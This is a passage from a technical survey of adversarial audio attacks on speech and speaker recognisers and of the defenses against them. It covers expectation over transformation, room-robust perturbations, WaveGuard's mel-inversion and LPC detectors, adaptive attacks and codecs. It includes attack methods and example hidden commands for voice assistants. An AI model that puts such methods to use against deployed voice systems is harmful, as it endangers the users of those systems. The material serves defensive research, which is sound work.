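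Randomizing the transformation looks promising because a perturbation fitted to one setting may fail at another, even one that differs only slightly. In *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020) added up to 800 samples of silence (0.05 seconds) to the start of recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. This leaves the recording's own samples unchanged but shifts where DeepSpeech cuts the signal into frames. The transcripts then differed from the target phrase by as many as 30 character edits. DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples, so a shift of 320 or 640 restores the original framing. The attack had evidently fitted the perturbation to that framing.

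### Averaging over the draws

The attacker's answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. Instead of minimising the loss at one setting, the attacker minimises its average over all the settings the defender might draw:

minimise |δ|₂² + c · E_r[ℓ(g_r(x + δ), t)]

Here r is the random setting, g_r is the transformation at that setting, and E_r is the average over settings, weighted by how likely each one is. There are usually too many settings to try them all, so the attacker estimates the gradient of the average loss from R random draws:

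∇ E_r[ℓ(g_r(x + δ), t)] ≈ (1/R) · Σᵢ ∇ ℓ(g_rᵢ(x + δ), t)

At each step, the attacker draws R new random settings for the transformation, processes the recording with each, and updates δ using the average of the resulting gradients. If the transformation has no useful derivative, as with MP3 compression at random bit rates, the attacker can use a straight-through gradient for each draw.

The gradient from a single draw is correct on average but varies with the transformation setting drawn. Averaging R independent draws divides the variance by R and the typical error by √R, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Each draw needs its own pass through the transformation and the recogniser, so an attack that takes an hour with one draw per step would take about 50 hours with 50 draws per step, unless the attacker processes several at once.

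Fewer draws per step may be enough, because the draws also average out over many small steps. In one experiment, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views of a three-dimensional object at each step, but reused up to 80% of them from the previous step to save computation. Others draw only one setting per step and rely on thousands of steps for the averaging.

With this method, they made a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different angles. They concluded that defenses based on random transformations "are not secure". But they found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and that too wide a range makes the attack impossible. Their extreme example replaces every pixel with a random value, which destroys the picture along with any perturbation. A defender of a speech recogniser is under the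 same constraint, because the words have to remain recognisable at every setting in the range.

A low average loss doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds at every setting. The attack may work very well at the mild settings and fail at a harsh one that the defender rarely draws. An attacker who needs reliable success has to check the settings separately or give the harsh ones more weight.

### Three low-pass filters

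Suppose a defender chooses at random between low-pass filters with cut-offs of 3, 4 and 6 kHz, each with probability one third. For simplicity, assume that each filter passes everything below its cut-off unchanged and removes everything above it.

An attacker who prepares only for the 6 kHz filter can put the perturbation at any frequency up to 6 kHz. The other two filters remove part of it. If the perturbation was only just strong enough to work, it fails against those two, and the attack succeeds only when the 6 kHz filter is chosen, which is a third of the time.

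With EOT, the attacker averages the losses for all three filters. There is no need to sample, because three passes per step give the exact average. A component of the perturbation at 5 kHz reaches the recogniser through one filter out of three, a component at 3.5 kHz through two, and a component at 2 kHz through all of them. The average gradient therefore gives the most weight to frequencies below 3 kHz. The attacker can also simply confine the perturbation to that range, in which case every filter c gives

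g_c(x + δ) = g_c(x) + δ

The whole perturbation now passes through whichever filter the defender draws. Only the speech still varies, because each filter removes a different amount of its treble. The attacker needs a single δ that works with all three versions of the speech, and about two thirds of a typical recogniser's mel bands lie below 3 kHz.

A perturbation that works with all three filters also works with the 3 kHz filter alone, so it can't be quieter than the quietest perturbation that works with that filter. It may have to be somewhat louder, because the wider filters let through sounds such as "s" that the 3 kHz filter would muffle. Apart from that, choosing a filter at random adds little protection over always using the 3 kHz filter. It mainly benefits ordinary users, whose speech passes through a milder filter two thirds of the time.

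Random choice also has a disadvantage if the attacker can try repeatedly. A perturbation that works with only one of the three filters has an 87% chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts, whereas always using one of the other two filters would stop all five.

Rounding with a randomly chosen step of 128, 256 or 512 has the same weakness, because a perturbation made of multiples of 512 passes through all three unchanged. Randomness should help more when the settings have little in common, such as band-pass filters that don't overlap, but the recogniser then has to transcribe speech from each narrow band alone. The randomly placed band-pass filter in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* caused many errors even on unattacked speech.

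### Perturbations that survive noise and rooms

Attackers used EOT on audio mainly to make perturbations survive randomness that no defender had chosen. Carlini and Wagner made their perturbations noise-resistant by averaging over random noise at −30 dB, about as loud as their original perturbations. The resistant perturbations had to be 10 dB louder, which would bring their mean level to about −21 dB, or a peak of roughly 9% of the recording's. An attacker would probably need a similar increase to overcome a defender who adds such noise deliberately. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) develops this use of noise into a defense.

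Playing a recording through a loudspeaker is a harder test because the loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, the walls add echoes, and the room adds noise. Acousticians describe the echoes with a room impulse response, which is what a microphone would record after a single sharp click. Convolving a recording with this response adds up delayed and weakened copies of the sound, which simulates playing it in that room.

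Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech by simulating all three effects. They confined the perturbation to between 1 and 4 kHz, convolved the altered recording with responses drawn from a collection of 615, and added random noise:

Conv_h(x + BPF(δ)) + w

BPF is the band-pass filter, h the room response and w the noise. The experiments altered four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song, aiming to make DeepSpeech transcribe them as "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". Every combination of clip and phrase yielded a version that worked in all 10 plays through a loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and in all 10 plays over FM radio.

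These perturbations were loud. Yakura and Sakuma report the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average power of the music and the perturbation rather than their peaks. It ranged from 13.4 dB, where the perturbation had about 5% of the music's power, down to 0.2 dB, where it had nearly as much as the music. In listening tests with 25 people per clip, 32% to 56% noticed something abnormal, though nobody made out the target phrase without a list of options.

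They also left out parts of the simulation to see which ones mattered, with "hello world" as the target. Without the room responses, the attack still worked, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 9.3 to −4.2 dB for the Bach clip and from 11.8 to −3.8 dB for the song, making the perturbation more than twice as powerful as the music. The attack failed with every other reduced version of the simulation. Averaging over suitable rooms therefore allowed the perturbation to be 13 to 16 dB quieter, relative to the music, than one that relied on loudness alone to overcome the echoes.

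The perfect success rate needs careful interpretation because Yakura and Sakuma selected these examples. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions 10 times each, which took more than 18 hours in a quiet room, and reported the quietest version that always worked. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) object in *Imperio* that this method requires access to the room and ties the attack to that room.

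Schönherr and colleagues' attack on Kaldi uses only simulated rooms. They randomly draw each room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long echoes last. The resulting examples worked in several real rooms that they had not modelled, even when the microphone received only reflected sound. Examples made with random simulated rooms were also more robust than those made with measured room responses. A rough simulation can evidently be good enough if it covers a wide range of rooms. However, Schönherr and colleagues assume that the attacker can compute a batch of examples and keep the most robust ones.

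### Full sentences in simulated rooms

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) tried the harder task of replacing whole sentences. They attacked Google's Lingvo recogniser, using LibriSpeech recordings and target sentences of similar length.

They first drew one simulated room per step and lowered the limit on the perturbation's peak whenever the attack succeeded in a single random room, which gave a quiet but fragile perturbation. They then raised the limit by 300 or 400 units in 16-bit audio and continued with much smaller steps. In the second stage, they counted an example as successful only if it produced the target in every room of a randomly drawn set, because an average can hide failures in some rooms.

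They optimised the attack over 1,000 random rooms and tested 100 recordings in 100 new rooms. Carlini and Wagner's attack never produced the target phrase in the new rooms. The robust attack produced it exactly 63% of the time with the 300-unit increase and 65% with the 400-unit increase. Lingvo transcribed ordinary speech perfectly only 31% of the time in the same rooms, so an exact match is a strict test. The attacked recordings had a WER of about 14% against the target phrase, slightly lower than the 15.4% for ordinary speech against what the speaker said.

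However, every listener heard noise in these recordings, compared with 6% for the originals. A further stage moved the perturbation below the masking threshold, which reduced the share of listeners who heard noise to 83% but also lowered the success rate to 50%.

The test rooms came from the same random distribution as the training rooms. The experiment therefore shows that averaging works for new rooms from that distribution, but it doesn't show that averaging works for other kinds of change. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their examples don't fully work when played in a real room.

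### Surviving only what the attack averaged over

EOT does not guarantee robustness to transformations outside the chosen distribution, though the robustness sometimes extends a little further. Dörr and colleagues found that Qin and colleagues' robust examples remained fairly effective with added silence, probably because echoes already contain delayed copies of the sound. The less audible versions were more sensitive to added silence. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, Dörr and colleagues had to add variation in timing themselves by shifting the recording by a random 1 to 320 samples during optimisation.

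Filtering and rounding differ more from an echo. Hussain and colleagues recreated the room-robust attack on 100 Common Voice recordings, where it had a 47% success rate, and tested whether their detector could recognise the resulting audio. The attack's optimisation had not included any of the detector's five transformations.

| Transformation | AUC | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling through 6 kHz | 1.00 | 100% |
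| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.93 | 95% |
| Shelf filters | 1.00 | 100% |
| Rebuilding from a mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 100% |
| Rebuilding from a vocal-tract model | 1.00 | 100% |

A simulated room mostly weakens and delays frequencies without removing whole ranges of them, so a perturbation optimised over many rooms can still rely on high frequencies. Resampling down to 6 kHz and back removes everything above 3 kHz. Rounding was the least effective defense, possibly because its error resembles noise, and a perturbation strong enough to survive echoes may also withstand some noise.

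The perturbations still affected the transcripts after the transformations. In one example, the target was "hey google cancel my medical appointment", and the transcript of the rounded audio differed from it only in the second word, which became "de laggle". After four of the five transformations, the transcript still ended in "appointment", a word the speaker never said. The original words were harder to recover than with Qin and colleagues' quieter attack, which does not account for room acoustics.

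An attacker who knows about the detector can include its transformations in the average, so these results don't show that the transformations defeat EOT. They do show that an attack built to survive echoes is a poor substitute for an adaptive attack when testing a defense. A published "robust" attack averages over the transformations its designers chose, rather than the ones the defender uses.

### Random defenses in speaker recognition

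*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* tests deliberately random defenses more thoroughly, but for speaker recognition rather than speech recognition. Its two random transformations are added noise and feature clustering. Feature clustering groups similar frames and replaces each group with its average. It starts from randomly chosen frames, so the groups can differ each time. Neither transformation corresponds directly to a random cut-off or bit rate.

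White-box attackers could get past both by averaging over random draws or by continuing the optimisation until the attack succeeded by a larger margin. Attackers who could only query the system did much worse. Some query attacks estimate a gradient by changing the recording slightly and comparing the scores, but a random defense changes the score even when the recording stays the same.

Suppose a useful change to the recording moves the score by 0.01, while the random setting typically moves it by 0.1. The attacker then has to average about 200 queries on each side of the comparison just to make the error as small as the effect. A white-box attacker doesn't need to compare noisy scores because each random draw gives a full gradient. Randomness therefore forces a query attacker to make more queries, but it doesn't necessarily remove the perturbations the attacker is looking for. The exception,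 a query attack that distorts the signal heavily, overcame added noise.

The researchers also combined the random transformations with adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. They then attacked with up to 300 random draws per step. Accuracy under attack fell as they added draws, until about 50 draws for noise and 275 for clustering, so a test with 10 draws would have overstated the strength of both defenses.

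Under the strongest version of this attack, accuracy leveled off at 60.6% with clustering, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training alone. The attack needed 27,500 passes through the model (275 draws at each of 100 steps) instead of 100. Noisy gradients probably don't explain the remaining 13.6-point advantage, since more draws no longer helped the attacker. The researchers attribute it to training, when random clustering exposed the model to more varied examples.

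This advantage held only under a tight limit on the perturbation, about 66 units in 16-bit audio. When the attack had no limit and aimed for a larger margin, it succeeded nearly every time, using a perturbation with about 3% of the speech's power.

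## Rebuilding speech from a mel spectrogram or a vocal-tract model

Filtering, rounding and resampling return a degraded copy of the input waveform. A more drastic transformation keeps only a short description of the speech and generates new audio from it. WaveGuard, a detector built by Hussain and colleagues, can use two such transformations, which were by far the hardest to attack.

### The mel spectrogram and its inverse

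The mel version first computes a log mel spectrum, as many recognisers do. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) gives each frequency in a frame a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the point in its cycle at which it starts. The program discards the phases and reduces the magnitudes to 80 mel bands. With typical 25-millisecond frames, about 200 magnitudes and 200 phases become 80 numbers.

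Getting audio back takes some guesswork. Undoing the logarithm is exact, but 80 band values can't determine 200 magnitudes, so the program uses an approximate inverse that spreads each band's energy over the frequencies in it. It then has to make up the phases. A common method is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, describe in these steps:

1. Give every frequency in every frame a random phase.
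2. Combine these phases with the known magnitudes and convert the result into a waveform.
3. Apply the STFT to that waveform, which gives new magnitudes and new phases.
4. Keep the new phases, put the known magnitudes back, and repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

The repetition helps because neighbouring frames overlap. With random phases, the frames have different values for the samples they share, and further passes reduce these differences. The result can sound much like the original speech, but its samples don't match the original's.

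Wu and Rajan have evidence that wrong phases harm recognition, even though recognisers that work from spectra ignore phase. They made two versions of recordings with the same altered magnitudes, one with the original phases and one with Griffin-Lim phases. The Griffin-Lim version caused significantly more transcription errors and sounded worse. When overlapping frames are inconsistent with each other, no waveform can have the intended magnitudes in all of them, so the recogniser measures slightly different ones.

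### Linear predictive coding

Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes the speaker's vocal tract instead. It predicts each sample from the p samples before it:

x(n) = a₁ · x(n−1) + a₂ · x(n−2) + … + a_p · x(n−p) + e(n)

The last term, e(n), is the prediction error. For each 25-millisecond window, the program uses ordinary linear regression to choose the coefficients a₁ to a_p that minimize the average squared error. Resonant sounds are easy to predict this way. A 1 kHz tone sampled at 16 kHz, for instance, follows x(n) = 1.848 · x(n−1) − x(n−2) exactly, so it needs only two coefficients. Hussain and colleagues used 20, enough for about ten resonances.

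In the vocal-tract model, the coefficients describe the filter that the throat and mouth form, and e(n) is the sound that enters it. That sound is a train of pulses from the vocal cords for vowels and noise for consonants such as "s". WaveGuard keeps the filter but replaces e(n) with random noise. A new window starts every 12.5 milliseconds, so every 200 new samples are reduced to 20 coefficients. AMR uses the same model but also transmits the pitch and the pulses. WaveGuard's rebuilt speech lacks both, so it should sound like a whisper.

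### What a perturbation has to change

Write D for the step that computes the description and R for the step that rebuilds the audio, so that g(x) = R(D(x)). If adding δ leaves the description unchanged, then

g(x + δ) = R(D(x + δ)) = R(D(x)) = g(x)

and the perturbation has no effect, however loud it is. A filter offers no such guarantee, because whatever part of δ lies in its passband goes straight through. To get past mel inversion, an attacker has to change the energy in the mel bands, and to get past LPC, the resonances. Hussain and colleagues expected this to be hard to do quietly, since these are the features that carry the words.

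The size of the change depends on how strong the speech is in that band at that moment. A component of the perturbation that is 30 dB weaker than the speech in the same band can raise the band's level by at most 0.27 dB, and to raise it by 6 dB the component must be as strong as the speech. In a pause, or in a band where the speaker has no energy, even a faint perturbation determines the level.

This argument is sound, but it separates mel inversion from an undefended recogniser less clearly than it seems to, because DeepSpeech computes mel features too. Any perturbation that fools DeepSpeech has already changed the energy in its mel bands, so a defense that preserves those bands doesn't obviously remove anything the attack needs. Hussain and colleagues say instead that existing attacks fail because estimating the magnitudes and phases distorts the audio enough that DeepSpeech computes different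 mel features from the rebuilt version. This is the brittleness explanation again, and it fits their finding that mel inversion detected attacks well over a wide range of band counts. The other transformations detected attacks best at intermediate settings and did worse when the processing was very mild or very severe.

### WaveGuard against attackers who ignore it

WaveGuard raises an alarm if the CER between the transcripts before and after processing exceeds a threshold. Hussain and colleagues set this threshold using 50 separate recordings and their adversarial versions. For DeepSpeech, it was 0.33 with mel inversion and 0.38 with LPC, so about a third of the characters can change without an alarm.

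They tested the detector on the first 100 test recordings in Common Voice. For the targeted attacks, they picked each recording's target phrase at random from a set of four that included "browse to evil dot com" and "hey google". They attacked DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's method and Lingvo with Qin and colleagues' quiet attack. They also computed a universal perturbation, a single untargeted signal that causes errors when added to almost any recording. It raised the CER above 0.5, their threshold for success, on 81% of recordings. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

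| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Qin and colleagues, quiet | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling through 6 kHz | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Shelf filters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion, 80 bands | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| LPC, 20 coefficients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

(The paper prints the resampling rate as "6000 kHz", a slip for 6,000 Hz.)

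The targeted attacks were equally easy to detect with every transformation, and the room-robust attack was nearly as easy. Against the universal perturbation, mel inversion did best, with 92% detection accuracy, but LPC did worst, with 83%. On their own, these results from Hussain and colleagues would give a defender little reason to choose mel inversion over rounding, which takes about a 500th of the time.

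These near-perfect scores also depend on the target phrases. Wu and Rajan tested WaveGuard on Carlini and Wagner's attack and got an AUC of only 0.67. Their targets were unusual because they used the wrong transcripts that their own untargeted attack had produced. Those transcripts shared many words with the original speech, so the text changed less when the perturbation failed. The change would also be small if an attacker only needed to alter one word in a command.

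### An attack on both transcripts

To get the target phrase in both transcripts, Hussain and colleagues used the objective

minimise c · |δ|₂² + c₁ · ℓ(x + δ, t) + c₂ · ℓ(g(x + δ), t), subject to |δ|∞ ≤ ε

They gave the two losses equal weight and left out the energy term, as the public code for Carlini and Wagner's attack does. Each attack ran for 5,000 steps. Whenever both transcripts matched the target exactly, the program cut the limit on the perturbation by 20% and continued.

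The straight-through estimator worked well enough for rounding and filtering. It also worked for resampling, but the perturbations were loud, so Hussain and colleagues switched to a differentiable version of resampling. The estimator didn't work at all for mel inversion or LPC.

Phase differences explain the failure on mel inversion. As with an uncorrected delay, the straight-through gradient is aligned with the rebuilt audio, not the recording. If the two differ in phase by an angle θ at some frequency, a step changes the recording's magnitude at that frequency by cos θ times the intended amount. At 60 degrees the step is half as effective, at 90 degrees it has no effect, and at 180 degrees it changes the magnitude in the wrong direction. Because cos θ averages to zero over random phase differences, the useful progress cancels out along with the errors.

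LPC is even harder to attack, because it rebuilds the waveform from random noise, and the result has no sample-by-sample relation to the recording. Hussain and colleagues raised the perturbation limit from 2,000 to 16,000 units, and the perturbation then peaked 2.1 dB above the recording. The CER between the LPC transcript and the target still stayed at 0.85, and the detector caught every attack. Even the unprocessed audio missed the target, with a CER of 0.34, evidently because the useless gradient from the LPC loss interfered with optimizing the loss on the unprocessed audio.

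They then wrote differentiable versions of both transformations. The mel version computed gradients through the STFT, the pooling and every pass of Griffin-Lim, and the LPC version computed them through the regression and the filtering. As in any BPDA attack, these versions supplied only the gradients.

### What the attack achieved

| Transformation | Starting limit ε | Mean largest sample change | Relative loudness | Target without transformation | Target after transformation | AUC |
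|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 100% | – | – |
| Resampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
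| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the transformation changed the transcripts of adversarial audio less than those of ordinary audio, so the attacks looked less suspicious than ordinary speech.

To get past filtering, the attacker had to make the perturbation only 1.2 dB louder. Hussain and colleagues' shelf filters turn down sound above 1.5 times the recording's typical centre frequency and below a tenth of it, which leaves a wide band for the perturbation. Getting past rounding took an increase of 8.6 dB. Six-bit rounding has a step of 1,024, about five times the mean peak of the perturbations that survived it, so the attack must have worked by pushing samples across nearby midpoints between rounding levels.

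Mel inversion and LPC were much harder to defeat. To bring the AUC below 0.5, the attacker needed perturbations about 30 dB louder than without a defense for mel inversion and 29 dB louder for LPC. The perturbations' peaks averaged 18% and 15% of the recording's peak, compared with 0.5% without a defense. Hussain and colleagues conclude that transformations based on how people hear or produce speech resist adaptive attacks better than simple ones do.

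Loudness alone did not defeat the detector. Hussain and colleagues also scaled up perturbations computed against DeepSpeech alone, to as much as 8,000 units, or −5.4 dB, and the AUC stayed at 0.99 with either transformation. Extra volume helps the attacker only if the perturbation was computed to work on the rebuilt audio.

### How strong the evidence is

The 0% success rates at the lower limits make both transformations look stronger than they were. Hussain and colleagues counted an attack as successful after the transformation only if the rebuilt audio produced the exact target phrase, but their detector tolerates differences of about a third of the characters. At a limit of 1,000 units, the LPC transcripts had an average character error rate (CER) of 0.29 relative to the target, which is within that tolerance.

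In the non-adaptive tests, both transformations reached 100% detection accuracy on Carlini and Wagner's attack, so neither caused a false alarm on these 100 recordings at these thresholds. Any later drop in accuracy must come from missed attacks. At the 1,000-unit limit, accuracy on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary recordings was 84% for mel inversion and 72.5% for LPC, which means the detector missed 32% and 55% of the attacks, respectively. Since 72% of the LPC attacks gave the exact target phrase before processing, at least 27% of all LPC attacks must have done so undetected. These perturbations were about 7 dB quieter than those in the last row of the table.

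The attack could probably be improved. It had 5,000 steps, as many as Carlini and Wagner allowed for fooling a recogniser with no defense, even though it had to satisfy two losses and pass gradients through a long chain of operations. It also reduced the perturbation only after both transcripts matched exactly, which was stricter than necessary to avoid an alarm. An attack that stopped improving the second transcript once it came within the threshold might succeed with a much quieter perturbation.

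The results for mel inversion are less conclusive than those for LPC. Even with a perturbation limit of 4,000 units, only 31% of the attacks produced the exact phrase after mel inversion, and the −15.1 dB average includes the failures. The success rate kept rising as the limit increased, so the gradients were of some use, but the experiment can't show whether the other 69% failed because no suitable perturbation existed within the limit or because the search didn't find one.

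The loudness figures are therefore upper limits on what a better attacker would need to evade these detectors on DeepSpeech. They may not apply to newer recognisers, which Hussain and colleagues didn't attack through the two transformations. For LPC, they also fixed the random seed, so the attacker knew exactly which noise would pass through the filter. A defender who draws new noise each time would force the attacker to average over many draws, which might require a louder perturbation.

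### Later attacks on WaveGuard

A more direct way to get past these defenses is to ignore the recogniser and imitate the acoustic features of someone saying the target phrase. *KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) does roughly this. It generates the command with a text-to-speech service, then adjusts a song until its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients resemble those of the spoken command. A second term in the loss keeps the perturbation small. The attack never queries the recogniser during optimisation and takes about 30 seconds per example.

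Without a defense, all ten of Wu and colleagues' commands worked on all five commercial speech services they tried. With WaveGuard, 64% still worked. Two earlier attacks that hide commands in songs did much worse. WaveGuard cut the success rate of Devil's Whisper, which trains a local imitation of the target service, from 70% to 16%, and that of NI-Occam from 24% to 4%. Wu and colleagues' attack could also account for the transformation by matching the features of g(x + δ) instead of x + δ, but they only propose this version. The 64% therefore comes from a non-adaptive attack that happens to work on the same features that WaveGuard is designed to preserve.

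The perturbation had about 6% of the song's power. In a listening test, participants described the altered songs as normal in 44% of answers and the unaltered songs as normal in 83%. Only 3.2% of participants could identify the command after two hearings. But hiding a command in music is easier than hiding it in speech, because a song has no words that the attacker must keep out of the transcript.

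*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) compares WaveGuard's transformations on ten clips from each of four attacks on speech recognition, counting a defense as successful if it changes the transcript. Resampling succeeded on 27 of the 40 clips and mel inversion on 24, but rounding succeeded on only four and LPC on two. LPC did much worse than in Hussain and colleagues' tests, where its detection was perfect, even though none of the survey's attacks took the transformations into account. The survey says LPC and rounding did poorly because perturbations made for playback through a loudspeaker are strong. Strength can't be the whole explanation, since LPC still detected Hussain and colleagues' scaled-up perturbations at −5.4 dB. Perturbations designed to survive playback may also change the resonances more consistently.

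One of the four attacks, SMACK, changes the prosody of a voice (its rhythm, pitch and stress) instead of adding noise. Mel inversion stopped one of its ten clips, and LPC stopped none. The altered speech itself is slightly closer to the wrong phrase, so an accurate reconstruction preserves that change. However, the attacker has a limited choice of targets, because the wrong phrase has to resemble the right one.

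Untargeted attacks can avoid detection by causing modest errors. Wu and Rajan change only those parts of a recording that louder sounds mask, either raising them to the masking threshold or deleting them. The attack uses no gradients or queries to the recogniser. On Common Voice, it gave DeepSpeech a WER of 39% to 44% relative to the transcript of the original audio, and WaveGuard detected it with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.56, barely better than chance. An idealised music codec would also delete sounds that nobody can hear, which may be why further processing adds little change.

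WaveGuard looks better on Whisper when the aim is to recover the words. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Whisper-small's WER with WaveGuard was 6.8% on ordinary LibriSpeech recordings, 15.5% under the standard gradient attack and 7.6% under the muting attack, all within a percentage point of the results with the low-pass filter. But the WER was 55.4% under the stronger of the two attacks designed to transfer between models, and 57.0% under the paper's own vocoder attack. On Chinese speech, WaveGuard reduced the CER under the vocoder attack only from 72.3% to 70.3%. None of these attacks was designed to get past WaveGuard.

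### Replacing Griffin-Lim with a neural vocoder

A neural vocoder learns to generate realistic speech from a mel spectrogram, so it can fill in the missing phases and fine detail better than Griffin-Lim. This should make ordinary transcripts change less and attacks easier to detect. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) found that, in systems that check a speaker's identity, a vocoder separated adversarial from genuine voices better than Griffin-Lim in every setting.

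A vocoder is also a neural network, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) put the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder in front of DeepSpeech 2, a later recogniser of the same family, which they trained with added noise. They then used Qin and colleagues' quiet attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. The WER against the true words was 37.2% when the attacker ignored the vocoder and 97.6% when the attacker included it. Even then, the attack did not produce the target phrase, and the WER against the target was 93.0%.

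On the undefended recogniser, the same attack had brought the WER against the target down to 5.1%. The vocoder clearly made a chosen phrase harder to produce, but the attack had at most 100 steps in its first stage and 25 in its second, far fewer than the 5,000 that Hussain and colleagues used. Causing errors took fewer steps still. In an attack limited to changes of about 328 units per sample, including the vocoder in the attack for seven steps raised the WER from 32.1% to 76.7%.

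*Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) provides the most informative comparison, because it covers two vocoders that work from mel spectrograms, MelGAN and Parallel WaveGAN. Only Parallel WaveGAN also takes random noise as an input. For each vocoder, the researchers retrained DeepSpeech 2 on a mixture of original and rebuilt speech, then ran 100-step white-box attacks meant to cause errors.

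With MelGAN, the WER under the strongest energy-limited attack was 84.2%, only slightly better than the 87.9% without a defense. Under the weakest attack, MelGAN raised the WER from 57.1% to 63.0%. With Parallel WaveGAN, the WER under the strongest attack was 39.2%, compared with 85.6% without a defense on the same smaller set of recordings. If discarding phase and fine spectral detail stopped the attack, MelGAN should have worked about as well. The protection seems to come from Parallel WaveGAN itself, and Mehlman and colleagues suggest that its random input changes the gradients at every step.

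They also added noise to the mel spectrogram before MelGAN rebuilt the audio, with more noise in the bands where an earlier attack had concentrated its changes. This lowered the WER under the same strong attack from 84.2% to 52.4%, but raised the WER on ordinary speech from 14.8% to 16.0%. When the attacker averaged gradients over five random draws, the WER under attack rose to 63.3%, which undid about a third of the benefit. Five draws is very few, given that the attack on random clustering in speaker recognition kept improving up to 275 draws.

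In Mehlman and colleagues' targeted tests, a 400-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack left a WER of 66.7% against the target phrase even with no defense, so its failure against the vocoders proves little. They report the averaging attack only for MelGAN with noise. Parallel WaveGAN gave the best protection in their tests, and it most needed testing against that attack because its input is random.

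## Codecs on which the approximate gradient fails

An adaptive attack on a codec can fail because the codec is a good defense or because the attacker searched badly. It is hard to tell which, because attackers usually use BPDA with the identity function in place of the codec when computing gradients. If the identity approximates the codec poorly, the attack can miss perturbations that would work.

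### MP3 and AAC in speaker recognition

*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* describes tests of seven codec configurations in front of a system that identifies which of ten people is speaking. The attacks only had to make the system name the wrong person. One of them, like Carlini and Wagner's, minimises the energy of the perturbation and stops when it only just fools the system. Another, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps along the sign of the gradient and clips the perturbation to a fixed limit after each step, here about 66 units in 16-bit audio. PGD continues after it has fooled the system, so its perturbations succeed by a wide margin.

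The table gives the system's accuracy when the attacker ignored the codec. The PGD attack took ten steps.

| Codec | Ordinary speech | Minimised attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0% |
| MP3, variable bit rate | 99.6% | 87.4% | 0% |
| AAC, variable bit rate | 99.8% | 89.7% | 0% |
| MP3, constant 24 kilobits per second | 96.4% | 87.6% | 0% |
| AAC, constant 15 kilobits per second | 92.7% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
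| AMR, 6.6 kilobits per second | 96.8% | 94.8% | 6.4% |
| Speex, 11 kilobits per second | 93.8% | 88.1% | 7.2% |
| Opus, 8 kilobits per second | 88.6% | 84.0% | 17.4% |

The researchers then put each codec into the attack and used the identity gradient on the backward pass. This worked well at a variable bit rate. Accuracy under the minimised attack fell by 59.8 percentage points with MP3 and 70.1 points with AAC, and the signal-to-noise ratio dropped by at most 4.1 dB.

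The identity gradient did not improve any of the white-box attacks with a fixed limit when the codec ran at a constant bit rate. The paper also classes AMR, Speex and Opus as constant bit rate. The minimised attack, which has no limit, still succeeded often, but its perturbations were 18 dB louder with MP3 and 20 dB louder with AAC than when it ignored the codec, or about 8 and 10 times the amplitude.

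PGD had already beaten most of the constant-rate codecs without taking them into account, so they aren't good defenses even though the identity gradient didn't improve the attack.

The extra 18 dB may not have gained the attacker much either, because ignoring MP3 and making the perturbation stronger might have worked as well. The minimised attack has a setting for the margin by which it must succeed. With a larger margin, and without taking the codec into account, it reduced accuracy with constant-rate MP3 to 29.3% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 42.1 dB, and to 0.4% at 30.4 dB. The adaptive attack's average of 34.7 dB lies between these two ratios.

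Carlini and Wagner's success against MP3 with the same identity gradient is probably consistent with these failures. Their attack could grow louder until it worked, and it needed about 15 dB more. The speaker recognition researchers note that their own 18 dB is close to this. Only the attacks with a fixed limit gained nothing from the identity gradient.

### Is the bit-rate mode the cause?

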